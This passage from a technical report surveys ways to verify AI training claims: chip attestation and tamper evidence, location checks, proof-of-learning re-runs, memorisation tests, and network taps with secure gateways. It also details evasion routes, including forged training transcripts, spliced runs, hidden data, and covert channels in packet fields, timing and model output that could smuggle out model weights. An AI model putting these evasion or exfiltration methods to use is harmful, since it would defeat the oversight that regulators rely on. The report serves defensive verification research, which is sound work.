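A developer could run its training alongside a small program that counts the compute and hashes the checkpoints. Attestation would confirm that the developer had loaded the version of the program that the verifier approved. This is possible but is not yet a product. Someone would have to examine the training code to be sure that the counter was recording everything, and attestation covers only the software loaded at the start. Even a perfect count would not include machines the developer had left out.

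The verifier must also trust the chipmaker, because NVIDIA issues the certificates and runs the service that distributes the expected measurements. A state that distrusts the United States would have to consider whether NVIDIA had signed firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging. Shavit recommends building the security parts of chips from published designs that any government can examine. Examples include OpenTitan, from Google, and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to use. The factory might not follow the published design, so a suspicious state might also want to take some chips apart.

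### Tampering

Attackers with unlimited physical access to a chip have defeated protections of this kind. A developer that owns its chips has this access and could get expert help from a government. Shavit accepts that remote reports may deter most developers but would not stop a determined state.

He replies that most physical attacks damage the chip, which inspectors can look for, especially if the manufacturer adds packaging that shows when somebody has opened it. A developer would need to tamper with every chip in the forbidden run, each of which would then be evidence, or risk inspectors picking an untouched one with an incriminating snapshot. In the earlier example of 38,600 chips out of 100,000, inspectors who recognised tampering only half the time would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip by examining 11.

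Ansari also argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident chips, which show signs of interference, instead of waiting for chips that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors take the same approach. It depends on inspections being hard to predict, because a developer that knew which chips the inspectors would choose could tamper only with the others. It would also fail against an attack that left no mark, and no published trial has measured how often inspectors would notice tampering with AI chips.

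### Checking where chips are

Between inspections, a verifier could use attestation to check that chips have not moved. A server with a known location sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal must travel both ways. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

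Location checks are further along than any other form of chip monitoring, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The Decoder described optional NVIDIA software that estimates a chip's location from signal delay and the GPU's security features. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced a wider compliance programme. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA GPUs will have to use the company's Fleet Intelligence tool to prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, though Meta alone planned to acquire more than three times as many H100s. The tool's records feed audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency.

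Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for location checks would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends using the results as leads for physical inspections, because the checks have "significant shortcomings". It also recommends that a trusted third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

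Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. In November 2026, legislators were considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could carry out its requirements. The company's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA put nothing in writing, but its new programme suggests that at least some of the measures are practical.

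The Chip Security Act, in the version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries. Options include location checks and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could move chips before an expected inspection. The act would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so it would do little to build a register of the chips American developers use at home. It also would not establish what any chip was computing.

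### Meters and guarantee processors

Current chips count their own operations. Ansari reports that the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and the attestation report does not include their figures. A chipmaker could add them to the report, which would probably be the cheapest way to get a signed compute figure. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest owner, because the counters have little protection against tampering. The figure would also cover all the chip's work, not just a single training run.

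Other proposals would build the meter into new chips. One design described by Ansari spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless the regulator has issued a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add up to about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A regulator would know the most computation each chip could have done, and could refuse to renew the allowance of a developer that withheld its records. Many governments would object to a foreign power being able to switch off their chips.

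The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can observe all instructions and data that go in and out. It would run published software that records what the chip does and signs the results, and it could encrypt them so that only the intended recipient could read them. If the parties agreed, it could also stop the chip from breaking a rule. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip.

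In principle, such a processor could support every kind of claim a developer makes about a run. According to Ansari, it could count FLOP without double-counting, record hashes of the training data, and account for all of a chip's output to show that the chip took no part in a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart point out that it could also take weight snapshots without relying on the AI chip's own firmware. Inspectors would still need the register to find chips without one of these processors.

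Engineers have not yet shown that this works at full speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what the second processor would need, including enough speed to encrypt the chip's traffic, a reliable clock and its own protection in case someone gets through the enclosure. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through this processor, and that a single processor is a single point of failure.

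Estimates differ on how long these mechanisms would take to develop and deploy. Ansari cites a forecast of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to spread widely, since developers replace their chips gradually. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and that engineers could add it to existing chips, which would avoid the wait for replacements. They also argue that governments could make up for much of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access to data centres.

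## Re-running sampled parts of a training run

A weight snapshot identifies the model on a chip only if the verifier can tell a genuine training transcript from an invented one. The verifier could test a transcript by repeating the training and checking whether it produces the same weights. But as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), a government that repeated all training would need as much computing power for its audits as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to re-run a few short stretches and learn something about the whole.

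### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea as a way for a company whose model had been stolen to show that it had done the original training. During training, the company saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the training settings. It then encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that a thief cannot copy it or claim to have been first.

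The verifier first checks the starting weights, which should either look random or come with their own proof of training. Otherwise, someone who stole a trained model could pass off its weights as a random starting point. In experiments with two image classifiers, a test for randomness detected training after only one update to the larger model and about seven to the smaller.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, treating each checkpoint's weights as the coordinates of a single point. In each epoch (one pass through the data), it picks the few segments with the largest movements, because honest updates tend to be small. For each segment, it loads the starting checkpoint, checks the declared examples against their hashes, and repeats the training steps up to the next checkpoint. The segment passes if the verifier's weights end up within a set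 distance of the company's.

### Why two honest runs differ

The verifier needs a tolerance because repeating the same training on the same data can give different weights. Computers round the result of every operation, so the order of operations can affect the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

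A GPU splits each calculation among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models differ in how many processing units they have and how quickly they fetch data from memory, so they add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. Even a single GPU can give different results if it schedules the work differently, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes. Each discrepancy is tiny, but they grow because every training step starts from the result of the last one.

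Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original. They trained a small image classifier for 200 epochs of 390 steps, then trained it again with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The two models ended up 96 per cent as far apart as two models trained independently. When they re-ran one step at a time, the gap was about 0.1 per cent of that distance. Software settings that force repeatable operations reduced the gap for the whole run to 57 per cent, but they slowed training considerably and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help with a larger classifier.

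Because of these results, the verifier re-runs short segments separately instead of the whole run. In the same experiments, saving one checkpoint per epoch kept the error well below the distance between unrelated models. Developers commonly save that many, so the scheme needed no extra storage for checkpoints.

### What a tolerance lets through

If the tolerance is wide enough to accept every honest segment, any false segment that falls within it will also be accepted. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest developer could fake a proof under the original proof-of-learning scheme with less computation than honest training requires.

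They also concluded that repairing the scheme and proving it secure would require results that learning theory does not yet have. To set the best tolerance, the verifier would need a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, and none exists. The verifier would also have to know that having the final weights does not let a cheat construct a convincing training history with less computation than real training would take. That depends on open questions about the many ways training can reach the same weights. Without these results, researchers can test a scheme against known forms of cheating but cannot rule out others.

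### Making the re-run match exactly

If the verifier could reproduce the developer's weights bit for bit, it would not need to allow for small differences. It could compare hashes instead of weights, and any mismatch would mean that somebody had made a mistake or lied.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The developer calculates in a more precise number format than the model needs, such as 64 bits instead of 32, and rounds after each layer. Most discrepancies between GPUs affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Occasionally two GPUs get results on either side of a rounding boundary, and one rounds up while the other rounds down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded any result close to a boundary, and the verifier rounds the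 same way.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. For every pairing of the three GPUs, the verifier's weights matched the developer's exactly. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. A dishonest developer could falsify some of the logged decisions, but the verifier needed only about 20 to 25 of them per step, so the developer would have little ability to influence the result. They leave a full analysis of that risk to later work.

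Storing the logs would be a serious obstacle for a large model. GPT-2 produced at least 18 megabytes of logs for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 550 petabytes, roughly nine thousand times the size of the text, and Llama would log more per token because it is a larger model. The developer would have to keep all the logs until it knew which segments the verifier wanted.

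*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the logs by forcing every GPU to add numbers in the same order, which leaves some of the chip's parallel capacity unused. Training a version of Llama with a billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on an older, smaller GPU. The software handles only 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train leading models in 16-bit or 8-bit formats.

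Neither method yet works for training that spans many chips. The order in which chips combine their results also affects rounding, so the software would have to control the whole cluster. For now, a verifier checking a large run has to tolerate small differences between the original and re-run results.

Exact matching would also make it easier to settle disputes. A developer that fails a check may say the auditor made the mistake. In Arun and colleagues' procedure, both sides save hashes of their checkpoints, and a referee finds the first point where the hashes differ. The two sides re-run the stretch of training just before that point with more frequent checkpoints and compare again, until they narrow the dispute to one operation in one training step. The referee recalculates only that operation, so a court could use such a procedure without owning a large computer. If each round divides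 the disputed stretch into 20, the two sides re-run less than 6 per cent of the training.

### A developer that knows the truth

Proof-of-learning guards against someone who did not train a model and wants to claim it with less computation than training would take. A developer that misreports its own run is harder to catch because it did the training, has the true transcript and knows exactly what it has to hide. It may also be willing to use more computation to produce a false transcript than it used to train the model, so a scheme that only makes cheating computationally demanding is not enough.

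Shavit defined the stronger requirement and called it proof-of-training-transcript. The developer gives the verifier a transcript for a particular set of weights. The verifier must then be able to establish, with high probability, that training according to this transcript would have produced those weights and that no other valid transcript could have. Without the second condition, a developer might hide the true transcript and submit a more acceptable one that also accounts for the weights.

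Choi, Shavit and colleagues studied a slightly narrower problem, proof-of-training-data, in which the verifier confirms which data produced the weights but not every training setting. The amount of data also indicates how much compute the run used, so a solution would let regulators check claims about both. The researchers propose tests against known forms of cheating but do not prove that these would catch every form.

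### Letting the data choose the starting point

The protocol takes two choices away from the developer: the starting weights and the order of the data. Before training, the developer calculates a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator:

seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a short number that the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. A public generator turns the seed into the random starting weights and the shuffled order of the examples. The verifier can recalculate the seed from the hashes of the examples, without seeing the examples.

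Altering a single character in the dataset changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the training data. If a developer trained on one dataset and declared another, the declared order would therefore not match its checkpoints. The developer would have no better way than guessing to find a false dataset whose order did match. It also has to finalize the data before it knows what the weights will be, so it cannot tailor the data to them. If data arrives in several large batches during the run, the developer calculates a new seed for each batch.

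The last examples in the shuffled order become a validation set, which the developer leaves out of training. The verifier uses them for comparison.

### What a checkpoint remembers

To test whether the checkpoints match the declared order, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. They define a memorisation score for an example d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation examples − loss on d

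If, for example, the average validation loss is 3.00 and the loss on a particular example is 2.95, the score is 0.05. A positive score means the model predicts the example better than comparable text it has never seen. The tests mostly use the increase in this score from one checkpoint to the next.

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The average score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on that data, then gradually fell. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a different data order.

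They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, publishes the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in larger models. By the end of training, when the updates are small, it was faint in the smallest model they tested, which has 70 million weights, but still clear in the largest, which has a billion. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) as later evidence that language models retain the rough order of their training data.

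The verifier can test for this pattern statistically by sampling examples from a declared segment and counting how many of their scores rose by more than the median rise for all the training data. If the declared order were false, about half the scores would. If 70 out of 100 do, the chance of a result at least that high under a false order is about 1 in 25,000.

### Removed, added and spliced data

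A developer might claim to have used data that it skipped, such as examples meant to make the model safer. To detect this, the verifier finds the 10 per cent of validation examples whose scores rose least. Few examples that the model trained on should have scores that rose so little. If the developer skipped half of a segment, the skipped half should behave like validation data, so about 5 per cent of the whole segment should have scores that rose this little. Dividing that 5 per cent by the 10 per cent for validation data gives 0.5, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

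In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate distinguished honest segments from segments with 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data missing, using only 1 per cent of the training examples. It also worked on the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but was too loose to be useful on the one with 70 million. A verifier can use a high estimate to choose which segment to re-run, but a high estimate does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

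Added data is harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test for examples it does not know about. The researchers added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more text from a different source, computer code, to one of the 18 segments. As they expected, the memorisation test did not detect the addition. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it gave visibly different weights from the reported ones. A developer could remove some declared data to make room for the extra, but the test for removed data should detect the removal.

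If the developer adds data throughout the run, no segment stands out, but re-running almost any segment should reveal the discrepancy. The tests can miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few segments.

A developer could also splice two runs together, reporting the early checkpoints of one and the late checkpoints of the other, which would hide what the second model learned early on. When researchers tested this, the weights jumped at the splice. The later checkpoints also showed no memorisation of the data from before the splice, whereas in an honest run memorisation fades gradually. Intermediate checkpoints that the researchers fabricated without training also failed the memorisation test, even when their validation loss looked normal.

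### The cost of the tests

The memorisation tests take little compute because they need only the forward pass. For every segment, the verifier measures the loss on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the segment's data. Two are of the segment's own examples, measured at the checkpoints before and after the segment, one is of other training data, and one is of validation data. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute.

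For Llama 3.1 405B, 1.3 per cent is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in about 15 days at the speed Meta achieved in training.

That figure excludes re-running any segments, which the full protocol also requires. The verifier first recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights. It then runs the memorisation tests on every segment and looks for sudden changes in validation loss or unusually large movements of the weights. It re-runs every segment that looks suspicious, along with some chosen at random. For each one, it calculates a relative error:

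error = distance between the re-run and reported weights ÷ average distance the two runs moved

If the error exceeds the tolerance, the verifier can repeat the segment to see whether hardware noise could explain it. Choi and colleagues leave open how to set the tolerances so that few honest developers come under suspicion.

### The odds of picking a false segment

Random re-runs have to catch whatever the cheap tests miss. If a developer has falsified a share f of the segments and the verifier re-runs n chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

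1 − (1 − f)^n

A verifier that re-runs 50 segments has a 92 per cent chance of catching a developer that falsified 5 per cent of the run, but only a 22 per cent chance if the developer falsified 0.5 per cent. To raise that chance to 92 per cent, the verifier would have to re-run about 500 segments. These figures assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If that happens only half the time, the 92 per cent chance falls to about 72 per cent.

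These odds are good enough to check a compute total. A developer that reports a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.5 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, has to hide about 37 per cent of the compute. If the hidden compute was used in 37 per cent of the segments, re-running ten segments at random gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Packing it into fewer segments would make the weights change more in each one, which the tests that need little compute are designed to detect.

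The odds of detection are much worse for claims about data. Half a per cent of Llama's training data is 78 billion tokens, nearly nine times as much text as the GPT-2 experiments used in total. A developer could fit a very large collection of forbidden material into that share. The earlier deterrence example needed a 77 per cent chance of detection, so 92 per cent would be enough and 22 per cent would not.

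The verifier must also choose the segments after the developer has committed to hashes of its checkpoints and data. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it would only have to run those segments as claimed.

Shorter segments take less compute to re-run but require the developer to keep more checkpoints. Re-running 1,000 steps of Llama's training at 16 million tokens a step takes about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or a little over four days on 256 H100s. Fifty such segments would occupy 2,000 H100s for four weeks, while fifty 100-step segments would occupy them for about three days. In 32-bit form, Llama's weights and optimiser state take up about 4.9 terabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take about 6 petabytes by the end of the run, and saving them every 100 steps would take nearly 60.

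There are two ways to reduce this burden. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run a chosen segment on its own cluster with more frequent checkpoints, so that the verifier can sample shorter pieces of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific work, spreads the checks over the run. At the end of each epoch, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to all that epoch's checkpoints. It then keeps only the segments drawn for checking and deletes the rest. A regulator could use the same procedure every week, which would also provide evidence during the run.

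### What a re-run cannot check

The most important gap is reinforcement learning. The seed depends on the whole dataset, so the data has to exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its training text as it goes, so the developer cannot hash that text in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply there. A verifier could still re-run individual updates from saved attempts, but it would not know whether the model had written those attempts at that stage or the developer had substituted others. The protocol also does not cover systems that train several models together.

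The protocol also misses small changes, so it cannot rule out that a developer trained on a particular copyrighted book, or that someone planted a hidden behaviour with a few examples or a slight change to the weights.

Srivastava and colleagues also question the memorisation test itself, because it relies on models briefly overfitting to recent data, which may not always happen. Arun and colleagues consider such tests too weak for anything valuable, because they lack rigorous guarantees. That judgement seems too harsh for a regulator that can also demand documents and punish false ones, but it is a fair warning to a state checking on a rival.

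Even a perfect transcript explains only the checkpoint that the developer presents, so the verifier still needs chip logs or similar records to find a newer checkpoint or an undeclared run.

### Trusted clusters

To re-run a segment, the verifier needs the developer's weights, data and code, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The share of the data the verifier sees depends on how many times the model passes through the dataset, with each pass called an epoch. If the verifier re-runs a random 1 per cent of every epoch, it sees about 1 per cent of the data from a run with one epoch, but about 87 per cent from a run with 200.

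Choi and colleagues suggest re-running segments on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. After the verifier chose a segment, the developer would load the matching checkpoint, data and code onto the cluster. The cluster would check them against the hashes supplied earlier and repeat the training. The verifier would need to learn only whether the segment passed.

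The developer would worry that such a cluster might leak company secrets, and the verifier would worry that the developer had rigged it to approve everything. Both would have to inspect the machines and software and guard them between checks. This should be manageable for a regulator and a company in the same country, but two rival states would need a separate negotiation to agree on the arrangements.

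The cluster must also be able to reproduce the developer's training closely, though not bit for bit. This requires similar hardware, which the verifier may be unable to get if the developer designs its own chips. The cluster also has to be large. Llama's weights and optimiser state alone would fill the memory of about 60 H100s, and the calculations need more. Re-running segments at a useful speed would take hundreds or thousands of chips, so the verifier would have to buy or borrow a substantial data centre.

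### Tests on larger models

The largest published test since 2024 that bears directly on these problems is of Liu and Sharma's system, which replays parts of the training on the developer's own chips. The verifier therefore needs neither a trusted cluster nor matching chips. A program running alongside the training records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch at every update. It repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that each follows the declared procedure. It also links the records into a signed chain that the verifier can check on a single processor core.

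Liu and Sharma tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On two H100s, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, in the quantities that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. In the same tests, the statistical method from Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data. This is consistent with their finding that the memorisation test cannot detect additions, which is why their full protocol also measures changes in the weights and re-runs segments.

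Replaying single updates is much more likely to catch false ones than re-running 50 long segments, because it draws many more samples. Each false update has a 1 per cent chance of being selected, so a developer that falsified 230 of them would have a 90 per cent chance of being caught. In a run of 1.2 million steps, as long as Llama's, 230 updates are only 0.02 per cent.

The weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make it hard to alter and assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable for their main purpose, letting researchers certify results for a public leaderboard, but a regulator would want a stronger guarantee, such as attestation. The largest model they tested had about a two-hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody appears to have published a trial of any of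 these schemes on a run that used thousands of chips.

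## Network taps and recomputation

A re-run can test a training transcript, but the developer writes that transcript, perhaps long after the run. A record made during the run by equipment the developer does not control would be stronger evidence. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, could make such a record because thousands of chips can train a model together only by constantly exchanging data over cables. If a tap hashes its copy and immediately sends the hashes to the verifier, the developer cannot later change its account of what the cable carried.

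Network taps are ordinary equipment. The company that runs the German stock exchange uses them to record trading traffic for regulators, and telecoms companies use them for lawful interception. The proposal to use them between parties who do not trust each other's hardware is new.

### Where to put the taps

In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, Cankaya compares three places in a data centre. The costs are estimates, given as a share of the whole data centre's cost.

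| Link | What it carries in a training run | Cost of taps |
|---|---|---|
| Outside link, to the internet | Instructions, data arriving, results leaving | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data the chips read, checkpoints they save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Compute network, between chips | Gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

Taps on the outside link are cheap because it carries comparatively little traffic. Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs serving customers would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times greater, equipment costing about $885,000 could hash all of it. That figure covers materials but not guards, shielding or installation. Cankaya compares it with the $9.3 billion cost of the AI company xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The compute network carries far too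 much traffic to record in full, so taps there would have to take random samples.

### Recording first and checking later

Two months later, Cankaya (2026), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a complete system in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The system is meant for an agreement between rival states that each have excellent hackers, such as the United States and China.

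The regulator and the developer first enclose a group of chips so that data can enter and leave only through tapped cables. Guards and cameras monitor the building, and sensors check for hidden radio signals. Each tap hashes small groups of packets, the units in which networks send data. It does not interpret their contents, so it can be a simple circuit with no software to hack.

The signed hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre, and a glass splitter gives the developer an identical copy. The developer recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets. Each side records when the hashes arrive, because a timestamp written by the tap could contain a hidden message. The developer keeps the plain data and can supply a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job.

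At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The developer feeds this data into an auditing environment inside its own data centre. The environment has at least three small, isolated clusters: one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and compares the results. The environment releases a verdict only if the clusters agree, and keeps it as short as possible. If nothing is wrong, the verdict might contain only the hashes the verifier chose.

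The system uses several clusters because rival states are unlikely to agree on one chip that both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering the visible circuit. If a state lacks fast AI chips of its own, Cankaya suggests that it use ordinary GPUs controlled by a small device it trusts. The device would give the GPU the inputs but withhold the developer's claimed result, so a rigged GPU could not copy it.

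Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Installation should take weeks or months, so the design uses parts that manufacturers already sell. Nobody has built the whole system to test whether it meets these targets. Cankaya also asked that *If you can't trust then verify*, a popular explanation of the design, stress that many pieces still need extensive work.

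Random sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. By the formula used earlier for re-run segments, 3,000 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that has falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, whether it has a thousand chips or a million.

### A gateway on the outside link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a tap on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Unlike an ordinary tap, which only copies traffic, this "Secure Gateway Device" would also intercept each packet and send on a cleaned version, to stop a developer from smuggling out the results of a secret job.

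Some of the numbers that packets carry to manage a connection are arbitrary, so a developer could use them to encode a hidden message. The device would overwrite these with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two, so neither side could control the result. A developer could also hide a message in the timing of packets, so the device would hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule.

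Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They note that other researchers have cleaned packets at 100 gigabits a second with existing equipment. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

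The largest remaining leak is in the text that the models write. Replaying inference can give slightly different results, so auditors have to accept small variations, and a developer could choose among them to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in under two days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the developer controls all the output. A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, addresses the same leak by measuring how well the declared computation predicts each token, because better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

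A more basic weakness of watching only the outside link is that the developer could train a secret model and use it inside the same data centre, for example to do research whose conclusions fit into a few lines of text. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device targets the export of results, and that detecting the computation itself would require further checks, such as taps on the compute network.

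### What Amodo has built

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has started to test some of the parts. *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a 32-core server that received artificial traffic over a 400-gigabit link and hashed it as it arrived. Every hash function the engineers tried kept up with the link when packets were 9,000 bytes, a size that AI data centres use heavily, but none did when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. The engineers also tried NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network processor that would take up less space than a server, but the fastest hashing method on it reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

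The fastest hash functions in these tests could be a problem because they use a secret key. In Cankaya's design, the developer would need the key to recalculate the hashes, but these functions are not designed to stop someone who has the key from finding two sets of data with the same hash. BLAKE3, which works without a key, kept up only with the 9,000-byte packets. Amodo also concludes that a server on every link would probably be unacceptable in a system with more than 10,000 links. It plans to try an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, but has not yet built that version.

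A tap also cannot reveal data that was inside the enclosure before the recording began, such as a secret checkpoint in a chip's memory. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to erase such data. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough further numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the right answers arrive in time, the numbers must fill nearly all the memory, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

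Based on tests on a server with H200s, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Wiping the disks too could take more than 24 hours. The test disk was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

Amodo is also creating a pilot recomputation system, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Perrigo's TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) described the field as the work of a small group of engineers. Of 17 engineering tasks that the approach requires, Amodo graded only four as active, with six not started and seven not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source testbed for a tap that monitors inference.

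### Why training is harder to check

This approach suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so taps around them record every question and answer, and auditors can check each answer separately. In a large training run, thousands of chips work together on every update. Taps around the whole cluster may record little of interest between the data arriving and the finished weights leaving.

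Taps inside the cluster would record more, but they are harder to install. A splitter can divert some of the light from an optical fibre, but a tap on a copper cable has to read the signal and resend it. NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 GPUs with copper cables. Google can link more than 9,000 of its own chips in a single pod, so a tap placed between pods might miss an entire leading training run.

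Taps on the storage network look like the best compromise for training. They would hash the data as the chips read it and each checkpoint as the chips save it. This would commit the developer to much of its transcript during the run, so it could not make up a different one afterwards. The verifier could then re-run sampled parts as described in the previous section.

Those re-runs would take a lot of storage or compute. To repeat one update, the auditors need the checkpoint from just before it, and saving one at each of Llama's 1.2 million steps would take nearly 6 million terabytes. If the developer saved one every 100 steps instead, the auditors would have to repeat about 50 steps on average to check one chosen at random. Three thousand checks would then repeat about an eighth of the run on each of three separate clusters, which would use several times Cankaya's 10 per cent limit. With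 300 checks, the clusters would together use a little under 4 per cent of the original compute. That would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1 per cent of the steps, but only about 26 per cent for one that had falsified 0.1 per cent.

Software changes can also break exact replay. Cankaya argues that auditors could reproduce inference results exactly, even on different hardware, if the developer logged the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a model of four billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed. Developers also update their software during long training runs, so auditors would need every version. Exact replay of training across thousands of chips remains unsolved.

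The packets can differ too, because an operating system may split the same data differently each time it is sent. A changed packet gives a different hash even when the developer has reported the computation honestly. The developer would have to store the original traffic or use networking software that always splits data the same way.

If a run spans several data centres, each site needs taps. Suppose two sites trained copies of a model the size of Llama and exchanged 810 gigabytes of updates at every six-second step. That would add about 1.1 terabits a second to the outside link, nearly twice the 600 gigabits a second that Cankaya estimates for all the traffic of a 200,000-GPU data centre. The low-communication methods mentioned earlier would reduce this to about 2 gigabits a second, too little to stand out by volume. Random sampling should still find it, because it would make up about 0.36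 per cent of the traffic and 1,000 samples would have a 97 per cent chance of including some. The developer would then have to show that this traffic belonged to a declared job.

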